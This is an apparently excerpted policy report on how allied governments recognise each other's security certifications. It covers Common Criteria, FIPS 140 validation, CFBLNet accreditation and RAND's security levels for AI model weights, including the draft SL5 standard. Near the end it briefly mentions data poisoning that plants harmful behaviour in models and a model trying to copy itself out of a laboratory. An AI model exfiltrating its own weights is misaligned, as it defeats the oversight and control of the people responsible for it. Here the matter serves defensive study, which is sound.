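Members can refuse to recognise a certificate when the product would protect classified information. SOG-IS (1999), the agreement among European certifiers, removes the duty to recognise certificates for any such use, and the Common Criteria arrangement of May 2000 has a similar exception. A refusal affects only that use, so a government could accept a foreign certificate for a firewall in its tax office and reject the same certificate for a SECRET network. The exception leaves room for national programmes such as Australia's high-assurance evaluations and for the separate approval of high-grade government encryptors.

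Even thorough evaluations miss serious flaws. Patel lists several that researchers found in products certified at high assurance levels, including ROCA, a fault in how some security chips generated encryption keys. Researchers also defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. These cases leave out the flaws that laboratories found and vendors fixed, so they do not show that evaluation is useless.

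### One validation for two governments

The US-Canadian scheme covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs a product's encryption. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run it together as the Cryptographic Module Validation Program. A private laboratory tests the module against the American standard FIPS 140, which has four security levels. Programme staff then review the laboratory's report, and one certificate covers both countries. Because Canada's own agency takes part in producing the result, Canada does not have to decide whether to recognise an American one.

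This scheme, too, is for information below the national security classifications. Under the CMVP's rules, American agencies use validated modules to protect "sensitive information" and Canadian agencies use them for "Designated Information". The two governments have integrated their testing more closely than the Common Criteria members have, but have not extended the shared certificate to SECRET.

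The programme has replaced FIPS 140-2, which dated from 2001, with FIPS 140-3. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, NIST approved the new version in March 2019 and stopped accepting most new submissions under the old one in September 2021. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep modules on that list in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones, so vendors whose products still relied on those modules needed new validations by that date to keep selling those products for new systems.

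Validation has been slow. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the 30 most recent validations took an average of 348 days. David Hawes, who manages the programme at NIST, said in January 2026 that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months.

Testing takes up only part of that time. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation for the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) estimates that a typical module at the lowest level needs two to four months of testing but takes about a year to validate. One Intel module spent 250 of at least 341 days waiting for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

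The queue shrank from 244 modules on 24 July 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 181 on 30 November (NIST, *Modules in Process List*). NIST named 172 of the 181, all submitted under FIPS 140-3. Only 13 were waiting for a review to start, nine of them since 28 October or later. Another 69 were under review, and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to resolve comments. More reviewers would therefore remove only some of the remaining delay.

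In a joint programme, staffing problems in one government can also delay the other's purchases. Lawlor estimates that about 15 people work on the programme. The NIST laboratory that houses the American side lost about 89 employees in a year, and Hawes said the queue would be shorter if it had kept them. During the US government shutdown in October 2025, reviewers could keep working, but the staff who handled laboratories' fees could not. A budget dispute in Washington could therefore have delayed a Canadian agency waiting for a module.

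In 2024 the programme tried to reduce the queue by issuing interim certificates, which required a less rigorous review and lasted two years instead of five. Both governments relied on this weaker review. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (atsec, 2024) describes the queue as much improved, while Lawlor says the measure did not significantly shorten waiting times. Both accounts come from companies that test modules for vendors, and a shorter queue at one stage does not necessarily mean that vendors get certificates sooner.

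### Certificates for products that keep changing

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, which the evaluators set up by following the vendor's instructions. The certificate no longer applies if a customer turns on a feature that was off in the tested configuration or installs the next software version. Module validations are similarly specific. Check Point, a firewall company, has separate entries on NIST's November list for versions R82.10 and R82.20 of its software, although both cover the same range of devices.

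Vendors may need to update their products every month, or within days of discovering a serious flaw. On 23 October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried a notice about three vulnerabilities in Citrix's NetScaler products, which manage network traffic and remote access. A customer with a certified version of such a product must either install a fix that the laboratory has not tested or keep a version with a known flaw. Usually the fix is safer, even though the certificate does not cover the updated version.

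Waiting for a new certificate before installing a fix could leave a product exposed for months. The wireless access point software FortiAP 7.4 was in the validation queue by 31 May 2025 and still there 348 days later, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. A company releasing monthly updates would have produced about 11 more versions in that time.

Old certificates can also give buyers too much confidence. Since June 2019, the Common Criteria portal has archived certificates after five years unless the certifier extends them, but a product can become insecure much sooner. It can also be hard to tell which certified products a new flaw affects, because the records are inconsistent and often do not show how products are related. *sec-certs* (2023) describes software that tries to solve this by automatically matching certificates to the main American database of vulnerabilities.

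Governments and vendors are trying to make testing faster. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project to automate parts of module validation, and Hawes wants to cut the process to days. A Common Criteria group published its first guidance on evaluating cloud services in February 2024 and revised it in March 2025. Automation works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether an encryption algorithm produces the correct output. It is less useful for judging whether a vendor has left an important function out of the evaluation.

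AI developers would face the same problem if governments certified the systems that protect model weights. Finished weights can stay the same for months, but the software that stores them, controls access to them and runs the model changes often. If each change required a new certificate, a developer might delay security fixes to keep its current certificate valid. Allied governments that wanted to recognise each other's certificates would therefore have to agree which changes a developer could make without a new evaluation.

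## Approving a network that five governments share

A network built from certified products still needs approval as a system. When the network crosses borders, the officials who could approve it answer to different governments. Each country can instead approve its own part and rely on the others' decisions about theirs. The five states do this on the Combined Federated Battle Laboratories Network (CFBLNet), a military test network they share with NATO.

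CFBLNet (2017) is the guide that sets out the network's rules. Version 1.0, dated September 2017, was still the public edition in November 2025, though the partners may have since changed some details in unpublished documents. The network's three principal participants are the United States, NATO and the Combined Communications-Electronics Board, which represents the Five Eyes. Armed forces use the network for trials, training and exercises, but not for operations. According to the military communications association AFCEA, a US Air Force centre has used it since 2023, including to try new ways of sharing data in real time at the Capstone 2025 event.

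### An unclassified backbone with encrypted compartments

The laboratories connect through a closed, unclassified network called the BlackBone. The name follows the red and black convention for wiring. The network's main purpose is to carry encrypted traffic between compartments called enclaves. Each enclave has a set security level, up to TOP SECRET, and is open to a set list of countries.

Encryptors at the edge of each enclave keep the backbone's operators from reading the traffic, as they do on an encrypted link between two national networks. SECRET and TOP SECRET enclaves must use encryptors with either NATO approval or the American "Type 1" approval for classified information.

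Some enclaves are permanent. The partners create others for a single activity, which the guide calls an initiative, and close them afterwards. The activity's needs determine a temporary enclave's classification level and which countries may use it.

Each partner provides and pays for the equipment on its own side of an agreed connection point with the rest of the network, and its accreditation authority is responsible for everything on that side. The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) coordinates management of the whole network, which has control centres in the United States, Australia and Europe.

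The partners have more say over each other's outside connections. Nobody may connect a SECRET or TOP SECRET enclave directly to the internet. An indirect connection must comply with the connecting country's policy, and every country in the activity must know about and endorse it. If a test has to join two enclaves that are open to different countries, the accreditation representatives of the partners involved decide case by case what protection it needs. This extra control makes sense because an intruder who got in through one laboratory's outside connection might reach information from all the others.

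### From the local check to the certificate

Take a test in which a British and a New Zealand laboratory exchange SECRET radar data to see whether their ship-tracking software works together. Both laboratories need accreditation as sites. In New Zealand, the process would run as follows:

1. The laboratory's security staff check that it meets the requirements for connecting to the network.
2. The local accreditation authority reviews their work and sends the evidence to the national accreditation authority.
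3. The national authority decides whether the site meets both New Zealand's standards and the network's. If it does, the authority formally declares this to New Zealand's representative on the Multinational Security Accreditation Board (MSAB), whose members come from the national and NATO accreditation authorities.
4. The representative considers whether New Zealand accredited the site in a way that satisfies the network's requirements. The national authority must resolve any security concerns the representative raises before the application can go further.
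5. The representative completes a Site National Accreditation Endorsement Certificate and notifies the board's chair, its other members and the network's secretariat. The laboratory may then operate on the network.

New Zealand follows similar steps for the test itself, checking the systems that the laboratory will connect for it. Its representative must issue the certificate for the test at least three working days before the test begins. Britain does the same for its own site. The test can start once two sites have both certificates, and a Canadian laboratory could join later, once it had both.

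New Zealand's representative endorses its laboratory, and the other governments receive notice but do not vote at any of these steps. CFBLNet calls this mutual recognition of accreditation. It is quicker than having five governments inspect every laboratory, and no country has to show foreigners the details of its defences. But the check between governments is weak, because the representative who reviews the national decision works for the government that made it and may be reluctant to reject a site that colleagues have already approved.

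A European defence-industry agreement gave partners a more direct role. Under its *Accreditation Strategy* (2009), a nation's own authority was normally the sole accreditor of a system that held only that nation's classified information. When a system for a cooperative programme would hold several nations' information, each participating nation supplied a member of its authority to take part in the approval. A joint panel can find mistakes that one country's officials have missed, but its members need time to study every system, and one member's doubts can delay everyone. It probably suits a few long-lived systems better than a test network with many short activities.

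CFBLNet also has a rule for deciding when a changed system needs approval again, a problem that arises with certified products too. The local accreditation authority decides with the activity leader and the lead country's national authority, based on what hardware and software has changed. If they decide against a new accreditation, the activity leader informs the partners' representatives and the secretariat. The laboratory can therefore install a minor fix without repeating the accreditation. The other countries have to trust the people closest to the project to recognise a major change, even though those people have the most reason to avoid delay.

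Each site's certificate has a fixed expiry date. The secretariat sends a reminder two months before that date and a warning four weeks before. If a certificate expires during a test, that site must stop supporting the test at once, but the other sites may continue. If New Zealand's certificate expired during the radar test, Britain would have nobody to exchange data with unless the Canadian laboratory had joined. Fixed expiry dates allow a partner's approval to end without anyone having to accuse an ally of poor security.

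### Weeks for a test, up to a year for a new partner

Besides the certificates, approval requires the country proposing a test to submit a package describing the test's purpose, participants, network design and security. The secretariat circulates the package to working groups on networks, initiatives and security. The security group makes a recommendation to the network's executive group, on which the United States, NATO and the Five Eyes board each have one representative.

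The guide estimates that approval may take fewer than 20 working days for a simple activity and more than 90 for a complex one. New partners and connections between different enclaves can both cause delay, because the security group may require changes to the network design. In exceptional circumstances the partners can speed up approval to meet an immediate operational need.

Accreditation runs alongside this process, and the guide advises participants to start it at the beginning. The figures are planning estimates and may not include all the work needed to bring a new laboratory up to its own country's standards.

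A country outside the core membership can take part as a guest if a core member sponsors it. Admission can take up to a year, because officials have to coordinate within their own government, find someone senior enough to sign, and negotiate a bilateral agreement. Ukraine became a guest in 2024 under NATO's sponsorship, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine Joins Combined Federated Battle Labs Network* (2024).

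A guest with no representative on the accreditation board may have to supply a statement of conformity, in which its national authority formally acknowledges that it followed an agreed accreditation process. The sponsor's board member or the board's chair passes the statement on. According to the guide, the possible year-long wait is due to the agreement between governments rather than these security checks, so a faster technical inspection might not shorten it.

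### A secure network does not give permission to share

The British and New Zealand laboratories cannot exchange their radar data until their governments agree, even with every certificate in place. The network's founding agreement, the Technical Arrangement, does not settle who may release, exploit or reuse classified data from a test. The participants therefore need a separate memorandum or information-sharing agreement that covers all of them for the whole test. According to the guide, people often overlook this requirement when they fill in the security part of the proposal.

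Information needed to run the network itself has a simpler legal basis. Partners can exchange it under the Technical Arrangement or under CJM3IEM, a Five Eyes memorandum on military information. The 2006 agreement on American digital certificates was an annex to that memorandum.

The separate agreement matters because a releasability marking specifies who may see the data but does not fully specify what they may do with it. New Zealand could trust the British laboratory's security and still object if Britain kept the radar data after the test or gave it to the company that wrote the software.

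The partners have few formal means of enforcing the rules against each other. They settle disputes by consultation and may not take them to a court or another outside body. A participant can withdraw from a test after consulting the others. If a laboratory breaks the security rules, its own country's lead official may disconnect it. An ally that distrusted a laboratory would therefore probably have to raise the matter with the lead official in the laboratory's country or leave the test.

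Companies can connect if a member sponsors them, they meet that sponsor's military standards for security and installation, and they isolate the connected equipment from their other networks. An AI company could in principle take part on these terms, but it would have to build a separate installation. That might be reasonable for one test but costly for a model that thousands of its employees and customers use every day.

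### The national rules behind each certificate

Officials who approve a system usually compare it with a control catalogue, a list of safeguards such as logging who signs in, limiting administrators' powers and installing security fixes. CFBLNet has no single catalogue that every country must use. Its requirements are based on national and NATO standards, so a certificate shows that a site passed its own country's process and met the network's conditions, but not that the New Zealand laboratory has the same safeguards as the British one.

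Even within one country, the rules can depend on who owns the system. DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide*, in its March 2023 version, lists the standards for networks that connect to the US military's main network:

| Owner and type of network | Standard for approval |
|---|---|
| Defense Department network, or a contractor's unclassified network | Department instructions 8500.01 and 8510.01 |
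| Contractor's classified network | Instruction 8510.01 and manual 5220.22-M, with approval by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Intelligence agency network | Intelligence Community Directive 503 |
| Another federal agency's national security system | Committee on National Security Systems Instruction 1253, plus an agreement with the Defense Department |
| Another federal agency's ordinary system | NIST 800-37, plus an agreement with the Defense Department |
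| Other partners' networks | Standards in a formal agreement with the Defense Department body that sponsors the connection |

Allied governments would normally come under the last row. The United States does not automatically require them to follow the catalogue it uses at home. Negotiators can accept an ally's own rules, add some American ones or write new terms for the connection. The Department of Defense's chief information officer then has to validate the arrangement. That office also publishes a guide that directs partners to American and international security standards, which may encourage them to adopt similar safeguards without a treaty.

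New Zealand and Australia follow their own national guidance. Their approvals are similar in form to the American ones, but the safeguards they require can differ. One country may require a particular test, while another lets the approving official accept an explanation of why the test is unnecessary.

A foreign official who learns only that a system has "approval" may not know whether that approval is full or temporary, or what conditions the system's owner still has to meet. American officials can authorise a system to operate, authorise it with conditions or allow it only for testing. DISA notes that the Defense Department's process no longer permits an "interim authorization to operate", but CFBLNet's glossary still includes an interim approval to operate.

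### What a partner can inspect

A country that recognises another's certificate can still learn about the system it covers. The proposal for each test must accurately show all connected enclaves and outside networks, so a partner can see whether the New Zealand laboratory plans to connect a national system. Partners can also receive findings about specific vulnerabilities from joint Five Eyes or NATO analysis teams. CFBLNet marks those findings as releasable to the Five Eyes and NATO, and to other participants where relevant.

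The rules for reporting security incidents require more openness. They sort incidents into three categories by their effect on users, including those in other countries. The most serious category includes possible compromises of classified information, long outages and widespread malware infections. Partners are meant to inform each other quickly, although each keeps its own policy on how to respond.

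The laboratory sends the evidence for a site's accreditation to the national authority, which passes it to that country's board member. The other members receive the certificate, but the public rules give them no general right to read the test results or enter the laboratory. People running a test can ask for more confirmation of a site's status through their own board member. This could reveal that a certificate is out of date, but not necessarily that a test was poor.

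The board's certificate gives New Zealand much less to judge by than the accreditation papers its agencies can request before sending information abroad. Officials who have worked with a partner's laboratories for years may think the certificate is enough, because they know how that partner approves systems. But officials would have good reason to request the papers as well for an AI laboratory that no allied agency has dealt with.

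### Connecting the five command systems

The clearest operational counterpart to CFBLNet is Pegasus, formerly called Griffin, which connects the military command systems of all five states. DISA's 2008 fact sheet *Multinational Information Sharing* describes it as linking national systems at the SECRET level. At the time, officers could use it to send email with attachments, share a map of where forces were and look up partners in a directory. Liaison officers posted abroad could also reach their own country's systems through it.

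Connecting the national systems is difficult because each also holds secrets that the other four countries are not allowed to see. Pegasus therefore uses cross-domain devices, which control what passes between networks with different security rules. Such a device can, for example, check an email's attachments and releasability marking, and block the email if the marking does not list the recipient's country. Encryption alone cannot do this, because it protects a message in transit without checking whether the recipient should have it.

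The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint/Allied Coalition Information Sharing* (2013), a US budget request for 2014, shows that the partners added services gradually. In the 2012 financial year, the agency supported testing, certification and accreditation of web services for all five countries and finished developing a way for them to publish files to each other. It planned to work on email and chat in each of the next two years. The wider American programme had already spent about $13.4 million on developing chat across network boundaries before the 2012 financial year.

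Engineers test new technology for Pegasus on CFBLNet before they put it into service. Technology that passes the trial still needs approval for operational use, because the command systems hold real plans and a mistake there has greater consequences. Under DISA's connection rules, a cross-domain device also needs an American authorisation separate from those of the networks it connects.

The budget document is unusually concrete about how much risk remained acceptable. It set the programme, which covered Pegasus and several other systems, a target of denying 98.5% of attempts by unauthorised users. Taken literally, a system could meet that target while letting 15 of every 1,000 attempts succeed. The programme also had a target of capturing 99.99% of unauthorised activity in its logs, so officials expected to detect almost all the intruders they failed to stop. A partner would want to know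 such figures before relying on an American approval, because some of the information at risk would be its own.

According to HigherGov, a company that summarises American government spending, a programme called SIPR REL also gives Five Eyes partners secure access to the United States' own SECRET network. The United States runs this network and controls the terms of access. Under DISA's rules, only a Defense Department body can request a partner's connection, and the department's chief information officer has to approve it. Officials report unauthorised connections to the military's network defence headquarters to be disconnected.

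Using an American network may be cheaper for a small ally than connecting its own, and it leaves fewer boundaries to secure. The ally also then depends on American decisions, much as it does for high-grade encryptors. Pegasus lets each state keep its own command system, but every new service has to work with all five systems.

A cautious accreditor who refuses or delays an imperfect military connection can unintentionally push people towards a less secure one. A Canadian general acknowledged to AFCEA that Canadian forces had sometimes exchanged information by commercial email where their network did not work with a partner's.

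### Top-secret clouds

A cloud is a large pool of computers and storage that many users share, and governments are planning clouds for their most secret data. If the five states connected theirs, an analyst in one country could search or process a partner's data where it is stored, without waiting for a copy.

Official accounts mention preparations for closer digital links but do not announce a connection between the five countries' top-secret clouds. UK Strategic Command's *UK hosts Five Eyes Combined Digital Leadership Forum* (2024) reports that defence technology chiefs discussed common standards and open architectures and signed a charter on new ways of working. Canada's Department of National Defence says they discussed cloud services and managing users' identities at their summit in November 2025. Canada and the United States also signed a certificate arrangement there, which the department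 expects will help them connect their identity systems later.

A Canadian brigadier general described one possible design to Breaking Defense. The cloud would meet top-secret standards but hold data of every classification level. Each piece of data would carry a tag and each user would have a digital identity, and the two together would determine what that user could open.

CFBLNet instead uses encryption to separate its SECRET and TOP SECRET enclaves from the others. An official who puts a file in the wrong enclave exposes it to that enclave's users. In a cloud that relies on tags, a wrong tag could expose the file to anyone whose identity matches the tag, possibly in several countries. A fault in the software that reads the tags could expose far more files. Designers can reduce that danger by encrypting groups of files separately, but they then have to control who gets the keys.

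To accept a partner's cloud, a government would therefore have to trust how the cloud was run as well as its buildings and computers. An Australian agency that put data in a Canadian cloud would depend on Canada to tag the data correctly, to issue identities only to people with the right clearances, and to revoke those identities promptly when people changed jobs. The agency would also depend on any company that ran the cloud, and would want at least some say in which of the company's software changes needed a new accreditation.

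A model trained on the data in such a cloud would be harder to tag than the files. If some files were open only to Canada and Australia and others only to Canada and Britain, the weights might reveal information from both sets of files. Unless the partners agreed to wider access, the safest releasability marking for the model would be Canada alone.

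## Security levels for model weights

A releasability marking would determine which countries may hold a model's weights, but not how strong an attack their storage must withstand. RAND (2024) proposed a scale for that. It focused on weights because they contain the results of costly data, research and computing, and because a company can guard them more easily than a design that an engineer can memorize. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already had the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. By RAND's count, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked.

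### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including six government information-security specialists and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the attackers' money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency could mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

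They then listed 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar computer intrusion, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen passwords. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks (including leaked signals), physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. The researchers included a method if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public.

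Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic security. RAND generally placed a protective measure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method that the measure blocks. For example, if a kind of physical intrusion scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the measures against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND then adjusted the lists of measures in further rounds with experts, because measures affect each other and a system needs other defences when one fails.

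The scores are rough, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states. RAND warns that its estimates may be too low for states, because many of their operations never become public.

### From SL1 to SL5

The table summarises RAND's 2024 levels. The feasibility estimate for SL3 also draws on RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026).

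| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | RAND's view of feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Multifactor sign-in, regular updates, basic staff training | Comes largely from using modern platforms and cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Requires industry best practice across the whole organisation |
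| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme | Achievable in steps within 6 to 12 months, by the 2026 estimate |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during computation | Costs much more in productivity and may require changes to data centres |
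| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very strict limits on suppliers | Not possible in 2024, and likely to need help from national security agencies |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces others.

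The definitions set a lower standard of assurance against stronger attackers. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim does so. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 also cover most, but not all, of the attacks they describe. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a system stopped 99% of attempts and a state made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A real state would spread its operations over many targets and learn from its failures, so the figure only illustrates that a system can stop most attacks and still be likely to be breached.

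Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A laboratory with excellent network security but a poorly guarded backup copy of its weights is only as secure as that backup, so an ally that inspected only the network could badly misjudge the laboratory's security level. The level depends on how well every copy is protected, including any that an allied agency runs on its own computers, which RAND calls on-premises deployment.

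The scale also assumes that the main threat from states is theft by foreign ones. RAND notes that securing weights will be much harder for companies in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. The same locks and software could therefore protect weights better in one country than in another.

### Where the experts disagreed

Experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, and differed over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Allied governments could skip the expensive levels if the first group is right, but would gain little by paying for SL5 if the second group is right.

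The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, but others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise is to let more people work with a model through software that prevents them from copying it. The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the system. Supporters considered these limits very useful and cheap, while opponents thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

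The experts strongly agreed on confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area where it does the calculation. They expected it to be a major improvement soon, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

### A rule to connect harm and protection

A SECRET marking reflects a judgement about the harm disclosure would cause, and it requires everyone who handles the document to follow particular safeguards. RAND's scale covers only the safeguards. It does not specify which level a model needs, so a company could secure a harmless model at SL4 and a dangerous one at SL1, and both labels would be correct.

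RAND's benchmarks refer to existing American standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the US government's highest standard for unclassified cloud services. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for TOP SECRET intelligence in restricted compartments. These references help an American agency judge how strict a level is, but the theft of a model held at SL5 would not necessarily do as much damage as the loss of a TOP SECRET paper.

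To set common levels, governments would need a rule for choosing a level of protection based on an assessment of harm. They would have to decide what someone could do with a stolen model, and then which attackers would want it for that purpose.

Suppose Britain and Australia agree that a certain model would help its holder break into hospital networks. British officials might worry mostly about criminal gangs and ask for SL3, while Australian officials might expect a hostile state to steal the model for wider sabotage and ask for SL4. They would agree about the model's capabilities but impose very different costs on the company that holds it, because SL4 requires isolated storage and special hardware.

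*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, contains a rule of this kind. NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The scheme is modelled on the US Department of Energy's categories of nuclear hazard and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and the agencies would publish them within six months.

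The rule would need regular revision. A model becomes less valuable to steal as newer ones overtake it, so its security level could fall over time. Attackers also improve, so a system that would have stopped OC3 attackers in 2024 might not stop them in 2028. Protecting a model's weights is pointless once its developer has released them to the public. If a laboratory in one allied country published a model, the other countries would also have less reason to pay for strict protection of their own models of similar ability.

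### A draft standard for SL5

RAND wrote its 2024 benchmarks as advice for security teams and said explicitly that they were not a complete standard. More exact versions have followed. In August 2026, RAND proposed 262 controls for SL3, chosen to counter 31 methods of attack and adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the main American catalogue of security controls.

Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary standard for SL5 in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip makers and government specialists. According to a June update by Thiergart and colleagues, the standard has 43 controls in ten families. SL5 needs far more controls, but this version covers only what an organisation must begin years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

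The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53. NIST explains that an overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular technology or use. For example, one control in the catalogue requires two people to authorise certain actions, and each organisation chooses the actions. The SL5 overlay focuses this control on actions that involve the protected models or their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to be a custodian with the highest level of vetting.

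The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, meaning that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. No company has to be operating at SL5 by then.

The attacker in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 people who are years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is intended mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Such a laboratory would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from the outside world, unlike a company that depends on selling the same model to the public.

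### An isolated network for the weights

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold the models and the computers that train or run them. Only code that has passed testing and has a valid digital signature may run in an enclave. Researchers, or AI models doing research, can try out less thoroughly checked code elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

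Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. This works because weights are enormous and most useful answers are short. At an outgoing limit of 100,000 bits a second, the connection could carry about 2,000 words of plain text a second, but a thief who used all of it would need roughly two and a half years to copy a model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each. By then the model would probably be out of date. These figures are illustrative, because the draft sets no limit. A laboratory that needed to send out video or large research files would have to set a higher limit, which would reduce the time needed to steal the weights.

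Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Staff would carry larger data transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several sites, such as an American and a British data centre, because the chips at those sites normally exchange huge amounts of data during training.

The wider SL5 network can extend to other sites if they meet all the same requirements. Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in a row, each from a different supplier, so that one company's mistake does not expose the data. Both must have FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or higher. If the government cooperates, laboratories may prefer the Type 1 encryptors it uses for classified information.

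An official in Canberra therefore could not reach an SL5 model in California over the internet. Her agency would need its own site on the network or its own copy of the weights. Either way, the company and the American government would have to trust an Australian building's security and staff.

### Rooms, chips and people

The draft bases its building requirements on Intelligence Community Directive 705, the American rules for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence. Any computer with a network path to the protected material has to be in a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, with windows only where safety codes require them. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material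 is stored.

Chips could be harder to obtain than buildings. An accelerator normally works inside an ordinary computer, its host, and an intruder who controls the host may be able to read what the accelerator is processing. SL5 accelerators must be able to block the host's access to their memory, prove their identity, accept only signed code, encrypt their traffic with each other and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for some of this protection, and that vendors do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attack.

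Designers have to include these features before a chip goes into production, so laboratories need to persuade manufacturers years in advance. Allied laboratories that all asked for the same features would have a better chance than one company or a small government asking alone.

The staffing rules put every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the protected models and critical systems. All employees fill in a long disclosure form based on the one for American government clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. The interval between rescreenings ranges from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5. Employees at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on later jobs.

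Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. A data centre needs electricians and repair crews as well as researchers, so escorting alone could take many working hours.

A company makes a SenL-5 finding, which is not a security clearance, from information that a private employer can lawfully collect. It cannot search a government's intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of government vetting that a private company can manage, but doubt that it would be enough against the attacker they describe. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, new laws or information from government.

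### Borrowing from the rules for secret clouds

Most of the remaining SL5 controls will come from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle SECRET information. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for the standard, IL6 combines four sets of requirements: FedRAMP High, the CNSSI 1253 rules for national security systems, an overlay for classified information, and the department's own additions, known as FedRAMP+. Where these conflict, the set later in the list prevails. SL5 starts from this combination, changes some of the control selections and adds its own controls.

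A cloud company already approved for IL6 would therefore have done some of the work already. A laboratory elsewhere in the Five Eyes would first have to work out which of its national controls match the American ones, and some differences might be hard to see from the controls' titles alone.

SL5 does not match any single classification level. Its computer controls start from a standard for SECRET, its rooms follow rules for compartmented intelligence, and RAND's original benchmark was protection equivalent to TOP SECRET. An equivalence table would be more useful if it compared buildings, staff and computer systems separately, because a single entry for SL5 would hide these differences.

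### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet published the detailed comparison with IL6. They have also not settled how much shielding the equipment racks need, or whether each enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Two of the four optional sets of assumptions in the online catalogue are still placeholders. It is uncertain whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

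Some gaps in the draft are unsolved research problems. The draft requires laboratories to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks on AI models, such as training examples meant to plant harmful behaviour. Nobody knows how to screen data reliably against a skilled attacker. The draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies should help, but this version has no measures specific to that threat.

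One open question that matters particularly to allies is how to vet people who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices. An American investigator may be unable to check records in New Zealand, and privacy laws may restrict how a company monitors its staff. Governments solve a similar problem by accepting each other's clearances, but companies have no such agreements.

Under the draft SL5 standard, the accreditation authority, who decides whether a site meets the standard, is the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives the same assurance as government accreditation. It is weaker than the arrangement for CFBLNet, where a national authority reviews a laboratory's evidence before the partners accept its certificate. An ally that accepted a company's SL5 declaration would rely on the judgment of an employee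 whose employer may lose money if the site fails.

### Levels for ideas as well as files

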